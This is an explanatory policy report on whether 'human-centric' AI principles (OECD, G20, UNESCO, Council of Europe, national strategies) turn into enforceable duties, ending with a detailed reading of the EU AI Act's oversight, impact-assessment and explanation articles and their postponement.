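# Whether "human-centric" language in national AI strategies becomes enforceable law

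## What "human-centric" means and how to tell whether a duty can be enforced

Human-centric artificial intelligence is the principle that AI should serve people, respect their rights and remain under their control. The phrase and its variants, "human-centred" and "people-centred", are standard terms in AI policy. They appear in the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and in policy papers from the European Union and governments including those of South Korea and Indonesia. Many of these texts are national AI strategies, which set out what a government wants from AI and what it will fund. Canada published what most observers regard as the first in 2017. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 95 countries with a published strategy by the end of 2025.

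A strategy rarely binds anyone outside government. It is soft law, a term for recommendations, guides, strategies and codes that state expectations but that no authority can enforce. Most AI policy is of this kind. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, compared 135 countries and classed 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks as non-binding. Its data stop in September 2025, so they miss laws that took effect later. An enforceable obligation is a duty in force on a named party, whom an authority or court can compel to comply or punish for failing to. One can only tell document by document how much of the human-centric principle has become enforceable.

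Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her application through an AI system it bought from a software company, and turns her down because her score falls below its cut-off. In AI law, the software company is the provider, the party that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The woman wants to know whether a machine scored her, why she was turned down, and whether anyone at the bank will look at her case again. If the bank ignores her, she wants to know who can make it respond. The answers differ greatly among countries whose governments all call their policy human-centric.

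### One phrase, several meanings

Part of the trouble is that the phrase came from human-centred design, in which engineers study the people who will use a product and fit it to their abilities and needs. *Human-centricity in AI governance*, a paper by researchers at three Finnish institutions, argues that policymakers adopted the idea without reworking it for government. The "user" of a credit-scoring system, for example, is the loan officer, so a design team could make the system a pleasure to operate without doing anything for the applicant.

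Policy papers most often use "human-centric" to mean respecting human rights. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote in 2019 that human-centric AI keeps human values central "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". For the applicant, that would mean protection from discrimination, some privacy, and a way to contest the refusal. The Finnish researchers object that rights are necessary but not enough for human well-being, and that a government that equates the two has lowered its ambition.

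Others mean human control over decisions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes meaningful control as combining understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility traceable to a person. The legal counterpart is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person monitor, override or stop an AI system. Early European Commission papers listed three forms of it. With a "human in the loop", a loan officer would approve each refusal. This is the only form in which the applicant can be sure that somebody saw her file. With a "human on the loop", the officer would watch the stream of decisions and step in when something looked wrong. With a "human in command", the bank's managers would decide whether and when to use AI scoring.

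The "human" in "human-centric" may also mean a collective. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reads China's "people-centered" principle as ranking collective well-being above individual autonomy, with an emphasis on social stability. On that reading, a scoring system that limits bad loans could count as people-centred even if it wrongs some applicants. The "human" may also mean an employee. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes putting worker representatives on a company's AI governance body, which would protect the loan officer. Colombian law already requires similar joint committees of managers and workers for health and safety.

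A single entry on the Irish terminology site Gaois contains two of these meanings. Its English definition describes human-centric AI as a tool for increasing human well-being, while its German definition says a person can always intervene or halt the system. A system could easily meet one definition without meeting the other.

Governments have also used "human-centric" to mean different things over time. In *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma (2022) reviewed twelve strategies published up to May 2020. They found that the EU's papers of 2018 and 2019 used the term broadly, to cover human agency, oversight and a fair transition for workers, while the Commission's 2020 white paper limited it to compliance with basic rights. Finland used the word variously as a generic adjective, for the well-being of citizens and companies, and for people's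 control of their own data, but never defined it. South Korea's working group made a "human-centered" society its main vision in 2016, also without defining it. When Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch tried to establish the European meaning in DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, they began by noting that no agreed definition existed.

The same looseness appears in larger samples. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and found ethical use of AI in 68 of them. Human rights appeared as a goal in 23, and respect for human dignity as a principle in fewer than 35. Fewer than 30 governments planned to focus on legislation or regulation. The coding recorded only whether a theme was present, so a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. The gap between ethical language and commitment is therefore probably wider than these figures suggest.

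The phrase "human-centric" is a poor guide to what a law requires. A statute can use it in its first article without giving applicants any enforceable rights, or give them a right to human review without using the phrase at all.

### What each kind of document can do

Governments tend to begin with soft law. Jones (2023) observes in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, a survey that its publisher last updated in October 2026, that AI governance often, if not always, starts with a national strategy or an ethics policy. Several kinds of measures may follow.

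| Document | Who issues it | Normal legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A government or ministry | None on companies; it steers the state's own plans and spending |
| Recommendation | An international body or a regulator | None; governments may give it political support |
| Guide | A ministry, regulator or regional body | None; it describes good practice |
| Circular | A minister or regulator, writing to the bodies under its authority | Varies; it depends on the legal power behind the letter |
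| Executive regulation | A president, cabinet or minister | Binding, within the limits that the constitution or a statute sets |
| Statute | A legislature | Binding on those it names |
| Treaty | States | Binding on states that ratify it; it usually reaches companies through domestic law |

Appaya and Ng (2024), in *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank report, draw the main distinction between soft law, which works through high-level principles, and hard law, which creates enforceable duties. The distinction holds, but soft law can still lead to binding duties. Strategies direct research funding and public purchasing, as Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma point out, and a laboratory that wants the funding has to meet its terms. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, similarly note that a government can make a voluntary standard a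 condition of selling to the state. The supplier then has a binding duty, though it comes from the contract. The loan applicant gains nothing from this, since she is not a party to any such contract and her bank is probably not a state supplier.

Circulars are the hardest to classify. Some only tell officials how to read an existing rule. Others rest on a statutory power to instruct regulated firms, such as banks, which must then obey. A bank may hesitate to ignore even an advisory circular from the body that issues its licence.

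Statutes and treaties, at the upper end of the table, can be harder to enforce than they appear. A legislature may create a duty and leave the details to later rules, so that for months or years nobody knows exactly what compliance requires. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines for private companies, and Prabhakar and colleagues use it to show that a statute need not come with coercive enforcement. Treaties take even longer to affect private companies. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first legally binding AI treaty and reports that 41 countries had endorsed it. Endorsing a treaty falls short of ratifying it, and a state that ratifies generally still has to pass or adapt its own laws before private companies have to comply.

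### Seven questions

A document's title, then, settles very little. These seven questions settle more.

1. Does the document have legal force? A detailed guide and a vague statute can describe the same conduct, and only the statute can create a duty.
2. Who is addressed? "AI should be fair" addresses nobody, because software cannot appear in court. The duty has to fall on a provider, a deployer, a public agency or some other party that an authority can find.
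3. Is a specific act required? "Shall" normally marks a duty; "should" and "is encouraged to" do not. The verb alone is not enough, however. A company that "shall endeavour to" promote fairness can nearly always claim to have endeavoured.
4. Does the duty apply yet? A law can take effect while some of its duties wait for a later date. There may also be a grace period, a time after a law takes effect during which its penalties or duties are not applied.
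5. Who verifies compliance, and by what kind of check?
6. Which authority can act? Somebody needs the power to demand documents, investigate and give orders.
7. What penalty or remedy follows? A fine goes to the treasury. A remedy, such as a fresh decision or compensation, goes to the person harmed.

Even careful readers can get the fourth question wrong. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a 2026 regulation changed the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. A high-risk system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because of the harm it could do. South Korea's term is "high-impact AI".

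The fifth needs some definitions, because policy writers use the names of four different checks loosely. When the software company's own engineers go through a list of questions about their credit-scoring system, they are doing a self-assessment, whether or not they have to show anyone the result. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the law's requirements before it is used. An outside body may carry it out, but in some cases the law leaves it to the provider. It then differs from an ordinary self-assessment in that the law sets the questions. An impact assessment is a written study, done before or during use, of how a system may affect people's rights. The bank would have to consider, for instance, how its score affects migrants with no credit history.

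An audit is an examination of a system or its records by someone other than the team that built it. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma note that some approaches to AI auditing examine the algorithm and others the process by which a company developed it. An auditor who examines the process might find the software company's paperwork in order and not learn that its system marks down applicants from one part of town.

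A duty can technically be enforceable without any of these checks, because the applicant can complain and a court can act on the complaint. But then a breach comes to light only when a victim notices it, and an applicant who does not know that a machine scored her has no reason to complain about the scoring. A duty that passes the test on paper may also not be carried out in practice. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework.

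### Turning a principle into a duty

Ethics guides are full of sentences like "AI should respect human autonomy." That sentence fails all seven questions. Suppose a legislature tries to fix it.

The drafters could start by enacting the sentence word for word. That would give it legal force, but nobody could break it because it doesn't say who must comply. They could then name a party: "A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans should respect the applicant's autonomy." The bank would know the sentence applies to it, but not what it has to do.

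The third repair is the difficult one because the drafters must decide what autonomy requires. It might mean freedom from manipulation, or the right to refuse automated treatment altogether. Suppose they decide it requires an explanation and a fresh decision by a person. The provision could then read: "A bank that refuses a loan on the basis of an AI score shall, if the applicant asks, give her the main reasons in writing. Within 14 days an employee with the power to reverse the refusal shall decide the application afresh."

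The next element is a start date, such as "This duty applies to every refusal from 1 January 2027." Without a grace period, the bank must comply from that day.

The drafters choose an audit to verify compliance: "The bank shall keep a record of each review. Every year an auditor who had no part in building the system shall examine these records and report to the financial supervisor." They then empower the supervisor to act on the report: "The supervisor may demand the records, order the bank to carry out a review, and order it to stop using the system."

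The last addition deals with breach: "The supervisor may fine a bank that fails in this duty up to 1% of its annual turnover. The applicant may ask a court to order the review and to award compensation." The 1% figure is arbitrary, but a breach must have some consequence.

The resulting article passes all seven questions, but it no longer mentions "autonomy" and has lost most of the principle's scope. It applies when a bank refuses a loan, but not when a bank offers one at twice the usual interest rate or when a landlord scores tenants. An employee may even satisfy the letter of the duty by glancing at the score and confirming it. The applicant might also find help in other laws. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that South Korea's data protection law gives people rights over automated decisions, which anyone who read only the country's AI statute would miss. Her strongest claim against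 the bank may rest on a law that doesn't use the term "human-centric".

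## The OECD principles and the strategies that repeat them

Governments that write that AI should be human-centric are often repeating a text they agreed at the OECD in May 2019. That text, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five recommendations on national policy and five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building or running an AI system, such as the loan applicant's bank and its software supplier. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye have told the OECD that their national strategies draw on these principles.

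### The wording in 2019 and 2024

The second principle is the one about human-centred values. Ministers revised it in May 2024.

| Part of the principle | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", followed by "including fairness and privacy" |
| What AI actors should respect | "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values" |
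| Values that open the list of examples | "freedom, dignity and autonomy" | "non-discrimination and equality, freedom, dignity, autonomy of individuals" |
| Example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Limit on the safeguard | "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art" | Unchanged, apart from "the state of the art" |
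| Dangers named | None | Disinformation and misinformation, misuse, and use outside the intended purpose |

In 2019 the OECD used "human-centred values" as a heading for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. In 2024 it changed the heading and listed human-centred values in the text alongside those three, as though they were something additional. The Recommendation defines five terms at the start, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "human-centred values". In a report to its council, the OECD (2024) explained that the new heading would match the text better and give privacy the prominence that governments now wanted.

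The change in the safeguard from "human determination" to "agency and oversight" may matter more. "Human determination" suggests that a person decides. "Agency and oversight" is wider, and a bank could plausibly claim to have it if an officer watches automated refusals without deciding any of them. However, the revision also added to the safety principle that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm. The OECD linked this addition to the debate about losing human control of AI that took place at the summit Britain hosted in November 2023.

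The transparency principle is more relevant to the applicant, and the 2024 revision both expanded and weakened it. The 2019 text called for plain information on the factors and logic behind a decision, so that she could challenge it. The 2024 text adds the sources of the data, among other things, but says AI actors should provide this plain information only "where feasible and useful". They should still give her information that lets her challenge the result.

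The Recommendation's definition of an AI system has passed almost directly into binding texts. The OECD updated the definition in November 2023, and the drafters of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty adopted the new version. A definition is easy to adopt because it imposes no obligations until a legislature attaches a duty to it.

### What a government takes on

A Decision of the OECD's council is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD calls it a "political commitment" and expects adherents to "do their best" to carry it out. Most OECD instruments are non-binding. The OECD's legal directorate maintains that members are still strongly committed to them because the instruments are based on consensus and evidence.

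By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 adherents, made up of the 38 OECD member states and eight non-members, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Saudi Arabia has since joined them, and Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* puts the number of non-member adherents at ten. Adherents agree to "promote and implement" the principles and to follow the policy recommendations, which are mild. For instance, governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research and should adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate". The text does not commit governments to pass laws on human oversight.

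The Recommendation applies less directly to companies than to governments. Through it, governments "call on" AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles, but no OECD body can order a company to do so. As JD Supra's *AI Watch* points out, whether a bank, for example, has to apply them depends on how its country has chosen to implement them.

The OECD follows up gently with governments. Twice a year it invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a public database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the adherents and the EU. Governments supply the entries themselves, and an initiative can be a scholarship scheme or a statute. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, made up of government delegates, then reports to the council on the progress of adherents as a whole.

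The OECD's first report on how adherents were applying its AI principles, in 2024, found progress on the human-centred principle but described what they had issued as "primarily non-binding guidelines or initiatives". The exceptions mostly imposed duties on the state, not on private companies such as banks. The report listed a compulsory rights assessment for algorithms that Dutch public authorities use, and a Canadian directive that requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system.

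The OECD also sent governments a questionnaire. Some replied that their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures, and several thought the principles insufficient without regulation. Only seventeen answered a question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the matching question about risks, so the replies are better read as complaints from some insiders than as a survey of the membership. Some respondents wanted the OECD to benchmark countries' progress. The revised Recommendation instead requires another report within five years, by May 2029, and at least one every ten years after that.

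### Pressure on countries that want to join

The OECD has real leverage over a government only when that government wants to become a member. Under the roadmap the OECD adopted in March 2024 for Argentina's accession, a candidate must accept all the OECD's substantive legal instruments, including the non-binding ones, subject to any reservations the OECD agrees to (OECD, 2024).

Argentina first writes a memorandum comparing its laws, policies and practices with each instrument. Where they fall short, it proposes changes and a timetable. Twenty-six OECD committees and working groups then review the country, each in its own field. The Digital Policy Committee looks at, among other things, whether policies and legal frameworks promote the responsible use of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Each committee lists the legislative changes and other reforms that the country must adopt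 before the review ends. The council decides on membership only after it has all the committees' opinions. The OECD set the same terms for Indonesia that spring.

A Recommendation that no authority can enforce against a member can therefore become a condition of entry for a candidate. A candidate that does not meet it risks delay or refusal, which matters to a government that has made membership a national project, as Romania's has. Its digital minister called accession the country's most important project since it joined NATO and the EU, and 90 representatives of 37 public institutions attended the session on 19 November 2024 at which the Digital Policy Committee adopted its opinion. According to Outsourcing Today's *Romania gets the formal green light of the OECD for digital policies*, AI governance was a focus of that review. By April 2026 Romania had 24 of the 25 opinions it needed, as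 Dumitrescu reported in *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*.

It is hard to say how much AI law the pressure of OECD accession reviews produces. Romania had already adhered to the Recommendation and, as an EU member, is subject to the AI Act regardless of the OECD, so its record cannot be used to separate the two influences. Reviewers also cannot credibly demand more of a candidate than members do themselves. If most members have implemented the human-centred principle through guidelines, a candidate with decent guidelines is doing the same. The reviews put pressure only on the state, and a loan applicant cannot bring a complaint about her loan to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee.

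### The G20 and UNESCO versions

The principles reached a wider group of governments within weeks. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders committed themselves to a "human-centered" approach and welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the OECD text. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. Its leaders called the principles non-binding. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so it has no real equivalent of even the OECD's modest reporting.

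The G20 principles kept the 2019 wording when the OECD later revised its own, so they still have "human-centred values" in the heading and "human determination" as the safeguard. Two governments can therefore appear to cite the same international standard when one means the older version and the other means the newer.

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, goes further in substance than the OECD principles. The OECD offers human oversight as an example of a safeguard, while UNESCO makes "human oversight and determination" a principle of its own. Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or legal entity, and people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. UNESCO's members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social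 scoring or mass surveillance, which is far more specific than anything in the OECD's five principles.

But this too is a recommendation. UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to submit such texts to their competent national authorities and to report on what they have done. These duties are procedural, so a government can meet them by putting the text before its parliament and reporting that parliament ignored it.

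### A treaty for comparison

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States that ratify it must adopt or maintain measures that protect human dignity and individual autonomy, provide for transparency and oversight, and ensure accountability for harm to human rights. They must also ensure that victims have effective remedies and that the risks of AI systems are assessed before and during use.

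The subject matter is close to the OECD's, and the verb has changed from "should" to "shall", but each state still decides much of the content. For example, a duty to adopt measures on oversight leaves open whether a person must approve each loan refusal or only monitor the figures.

The convention gives states the most latitude over private companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it declared that it would take other appropriate measures, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU filed a declaration on private actors when it ratified. A bank is nearly always a private actor, so the applicant's position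 under the treaty depends on which option her government chooses. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

Ratification has been slow. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2025 figure of 41 endorsing countries probably counts the EU's member states individually. The Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists Canada, Japan, Israel, Georgia and Iceland as having signed but not ratified.

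The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It enters into force about three months after the fifth. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe did not announce entry into force when the EU ratified the treaty or when Albania signed it, and in mid-2026 the treaty was probably still short of its threshold.

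Put to the seven questions, the two texts compare as follows.

| Question | OECD principle on human-centred values | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | None; a political commitment | Binding on states that ratify, once it is in force |
| Who is addressed? | Adhering governments and all AI actors | States; private companies only through domestic measures |
| A specific act? | No; safeguards that suit the context | In part; states must adopt measures but largely choose them |
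| Does it apply yet? | As an expectation, since 2019 | Only after five ratifications and a waiting period |
| Who verifies? | A committee of governments, mainly from governments' own entries | A conference of the states that have joined, from their own reports |
| Which authority can act? | None | National bodies that each state must set up or designate |
| Penalty or remedy? | None | Remedies under national law; no fine on a state that falls short |

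The OECD principle fails on the first question and on nearly every later one. The treaty does better, but each improvement depends on a national legislature or regulator acting later.

### What researchers found in the strategies

Most governments first used this language in their national strategies, and several teams have read those strategies to see what the language amounted to. The earlier studies are now dated because they cover documents written before ChatGPT and before any of the recent AI statutes.

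Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation in London, published *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* with a Stanford University programme in 2020, and a second edition followed in 2021. The report covers whether governments' strategies explicitly mention human rights and what each government proposed to do about them. Many strategies mentioned human rights but few gave details, and some referred to "ethical" or "human-centric" AI where they could have named a right. The wording matters because a right to privacy or equal treatment usually has a court and case law behind it. An applicant can cite such a right to a judge, but no one has yet won a case by arguing that a credit score was not human-centric enough.

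Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma read twelve strategies more closely and also found that the wording committed no one to much. Neither study could show what governments did afterwards.

Scott Shackelford and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from a larger set of more than forty national strategies. In *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2021), they looked for shared norms such as transparency, accountability and human-centred design, and found governments converging, chiefly on the idea that AI should benefit the public. They were interested in international law, where the consistent practice of states can eventually become a binding rule. If that happened here, the repeated principles would have some legal force even without a statute.

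The evidence that national strategies are turning the OECD principles into customary law by repeating them is weak, though the argument is reasonable. A practice becomes customary law only when states follow it because they believe they are legally obliged to, and a strategy that repeats an expressly non-binding recommendation suggests that the state does not believe this. Public benefit is also about the easiest norm to agree on, since a government can claim that almost any AI project serves it.

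In Faveri and Bhasin's 2026 coding, the nearest successor to these studies, ethics again featured far more prominently than human rights. The pattern that Global Partners Digital noticed has therefore outlasted the first generation of strategies. In its 2024 report, the OECD found that most strategies address human-centred values and fairness, which sounds more encouraging. The two findings are compatible, because the OECD was checking whether governments had taken up its themes.

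A better test is what governments do with the AI they run themselves, since they can impose duties there without a new law or objections from companies. The OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government* has figures for 36 member countries. All have at least one safeguard, but only 14 require a risk assessment before a public body puts a system into use, and 11 carry out audits afterwards. Six keep an open register where citizens can look up the algorithms their government uses.

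## The European Union: from voluntary ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In the spring of 2019, the European Union settled on much the same principles as the OECD. It then wrote some of them into a statute that binds private companies, which few OECD members had done.

The EU began with nonbinding guidelines. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI from industry, universities and civil society. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented its final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements. The first is "human agency and oversight", followed by technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being,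 and accountability. *Human agency and oversight*, a page from the research ethics project PANELFIT, quotes the core sentence, that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making". The Commission backed the guidelines, also on 8 April, in a communication called *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, which is the subject of Gasparotti and Hoffmann's policy brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019).

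The last chapter of the guidelines turned the requirements into a checklist, mainly for developers and deployers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted at the time. Its first question was whether the company had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A company that had not could still sell the system. Completing the list also gave no legal protection. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the High-Level Expert Group on AI's warning that doing so was "not evidence of legal compliance". After a pilot in 2019, the group issued a revised version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). It was still a self-assessment, and no authority ever had a right to see the answers.

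The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The checklist's section on human oversight became Article 14, and its question about an impact assessment became Article 27. Other parts remained voluntary. The Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct and suggests that these draw on the 2019 guidelines.

### Why the words "human-centric" create no duty

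Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments kept this wording.

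Article 1 has full legal force, but no one can breach it because it names no provider or deployer and requires no act. It therefore fails on the second and third of the seven questions. Taken literally, it even favours more AI, because the legislature wants to promote "uptake". A bank contributes to that by buying a credit-scoring system.

The phrase also appears in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the legislators' reasons. Recitals have even less legal force. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble is not binding and cannot justify departing from the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that recitals still have some influence because authorities and courts read the articles in light of them.

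A purpose clause can help decide a doubtful case, but only if another article has already created a duty. Suppose a bank has one employee overseeing 40,000 automated credit decisions a year, and a judge has to decide whether that oversight is "appropriate and proportionate". The judge could cite the human-centric purpose and demand more staff, but the bank's lawyer could cite innovation and the internal market from the same article.

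### The articles that do create duties

Four articles carry most of the human-centric principle for high-risk systems. They do not all apply yet.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, through 16 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and inform those it affects | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
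| 27 | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority | Each member state decides |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | Each member state decides |

Like "AI should be fair", the main sentence of Article 14 has the AI system as its subject and doesn't name who is responsible. Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting the requirement. The software company that sells the credit-scoring system must build it so that the bank's staff can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a score, and halt the system. The company must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.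 A screen that shows the main factors behind each score and a button to override it would meet much of the requirement.

However, nobody has to press the button. For some biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. It has no such rule for credit, so a bank can let the system refuse applicants with only a "human on the loop". The Act does not address whether officers in that position catch many errors, which is an empirical question.

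Article 26 sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who may only forward doubtful cases to a manager arguably lacks that authority. The bank must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. A bank satisfies its duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on it.

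Article 27 covers relatively few private companies. It applies to a bank that scores loan applicants, but not to an ordinary private employer that uses AI to sift job applications. Before first use, the bank must write down how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what specific harm they may suffer, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how to complain. It must then send the result to the authority on a standard form. But Article 27 gives the authority no power of approval, does not oblige the bank to publish anything, and sets no level of risk at which the bank must abandon the system. Under Article 27, a bank could record that the score disadvantages migrants with no credit history, describe a complaints procedure, and carry on, although discrimination law might stop it.

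Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives the applicant a right of her own. It applies when a deployer, here the bank, bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank. She has this right even if a loan officer made the final decision, but it does not entitle her to a new one.

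Article 99 sets maximum fines in three tiers. The highest, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is for practices the Act prohibits. The middle tier, €15 million or 3%, is for breaches of the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 16 and 26. The lowest, €7.5 million or 1%, is for giving authorities misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks up to €60 million for neglecting oversight, while a software start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000 for the same breach.

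Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list of duties that carry these fines. Member states must still set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaching them, but a bank that skips its impact assessment may face a large fine in one country and a warning in another. The Commission's AI Office can impose the middle-tier fine for a breach of any article, though only for the systems it supervises, and it does not supervise an ordinary bank using someone else's software.

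### Who verifies compliance

The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems are normally high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit scoring but not systems that detect financial fraud. A provider must put a listed system through a conformity assessment before selling it.

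In seven of the eight areas, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, which is an outside assessor approved by a member state. Even then, a provider that fully applies the official technical standards can choose to do its own assessment. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that biometrics is currently the only listed area with outside assessment. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the procedure in the law on that product, which often involves an outside body.

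The company that built the credit-scoring system therefore assesses it without an outside audit, signs a declaration that it conforms, attaches the CE mark, and registers it in an EU database. This process is still much more demanding than the 2019 checklist, because the legislature decided what the company must assess, the company must keep the paperwork for ten years, and an authority can demand to see it. The Commission may also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new statute.

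Providers can avoid these requirements only by treating a listed system as not high-risk. They may do so if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document that conclusion and register the system. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and fine a provider that tried to evade the rules. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes credit scoring, so the bank's supplier cannot use it.

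Once a system is on the market, a national market surveillance authority checks it. For systems used in a bank's lending, this will normally be the financial supervisor that already inspects the bank. The authority can obtain the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted other methods. If it finds a breach, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct it, and can then restrict the system or take it off the market. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request the documents through this authority and ask it to arrange a technical test.

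These powers help a supervisor check whether a scoring system marks down applicants from one part of town. They are less useful to an individual applicant. Article 85 allows anyone to complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and does not have to rule on the applicant's case.

People also need an authority to complain to. Member states had to appoint theirs by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Nearly a year later, the Parliament and Council still cited delays in appointing national authorities as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

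### The Digital Omnibus on AI

That postponement is the most important change to the Act so far. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied.

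The duties that give effect to the human-centric principle now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first recital of the regulation that postponed them repeats that the Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

The official reason for the extension is that the duties were coming into force before technical standards, guidance and national authorities were ready. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what "effective" oversight means, without knowing whether the authority will agree. The Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also cites technical standards as a reason for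 the extension.

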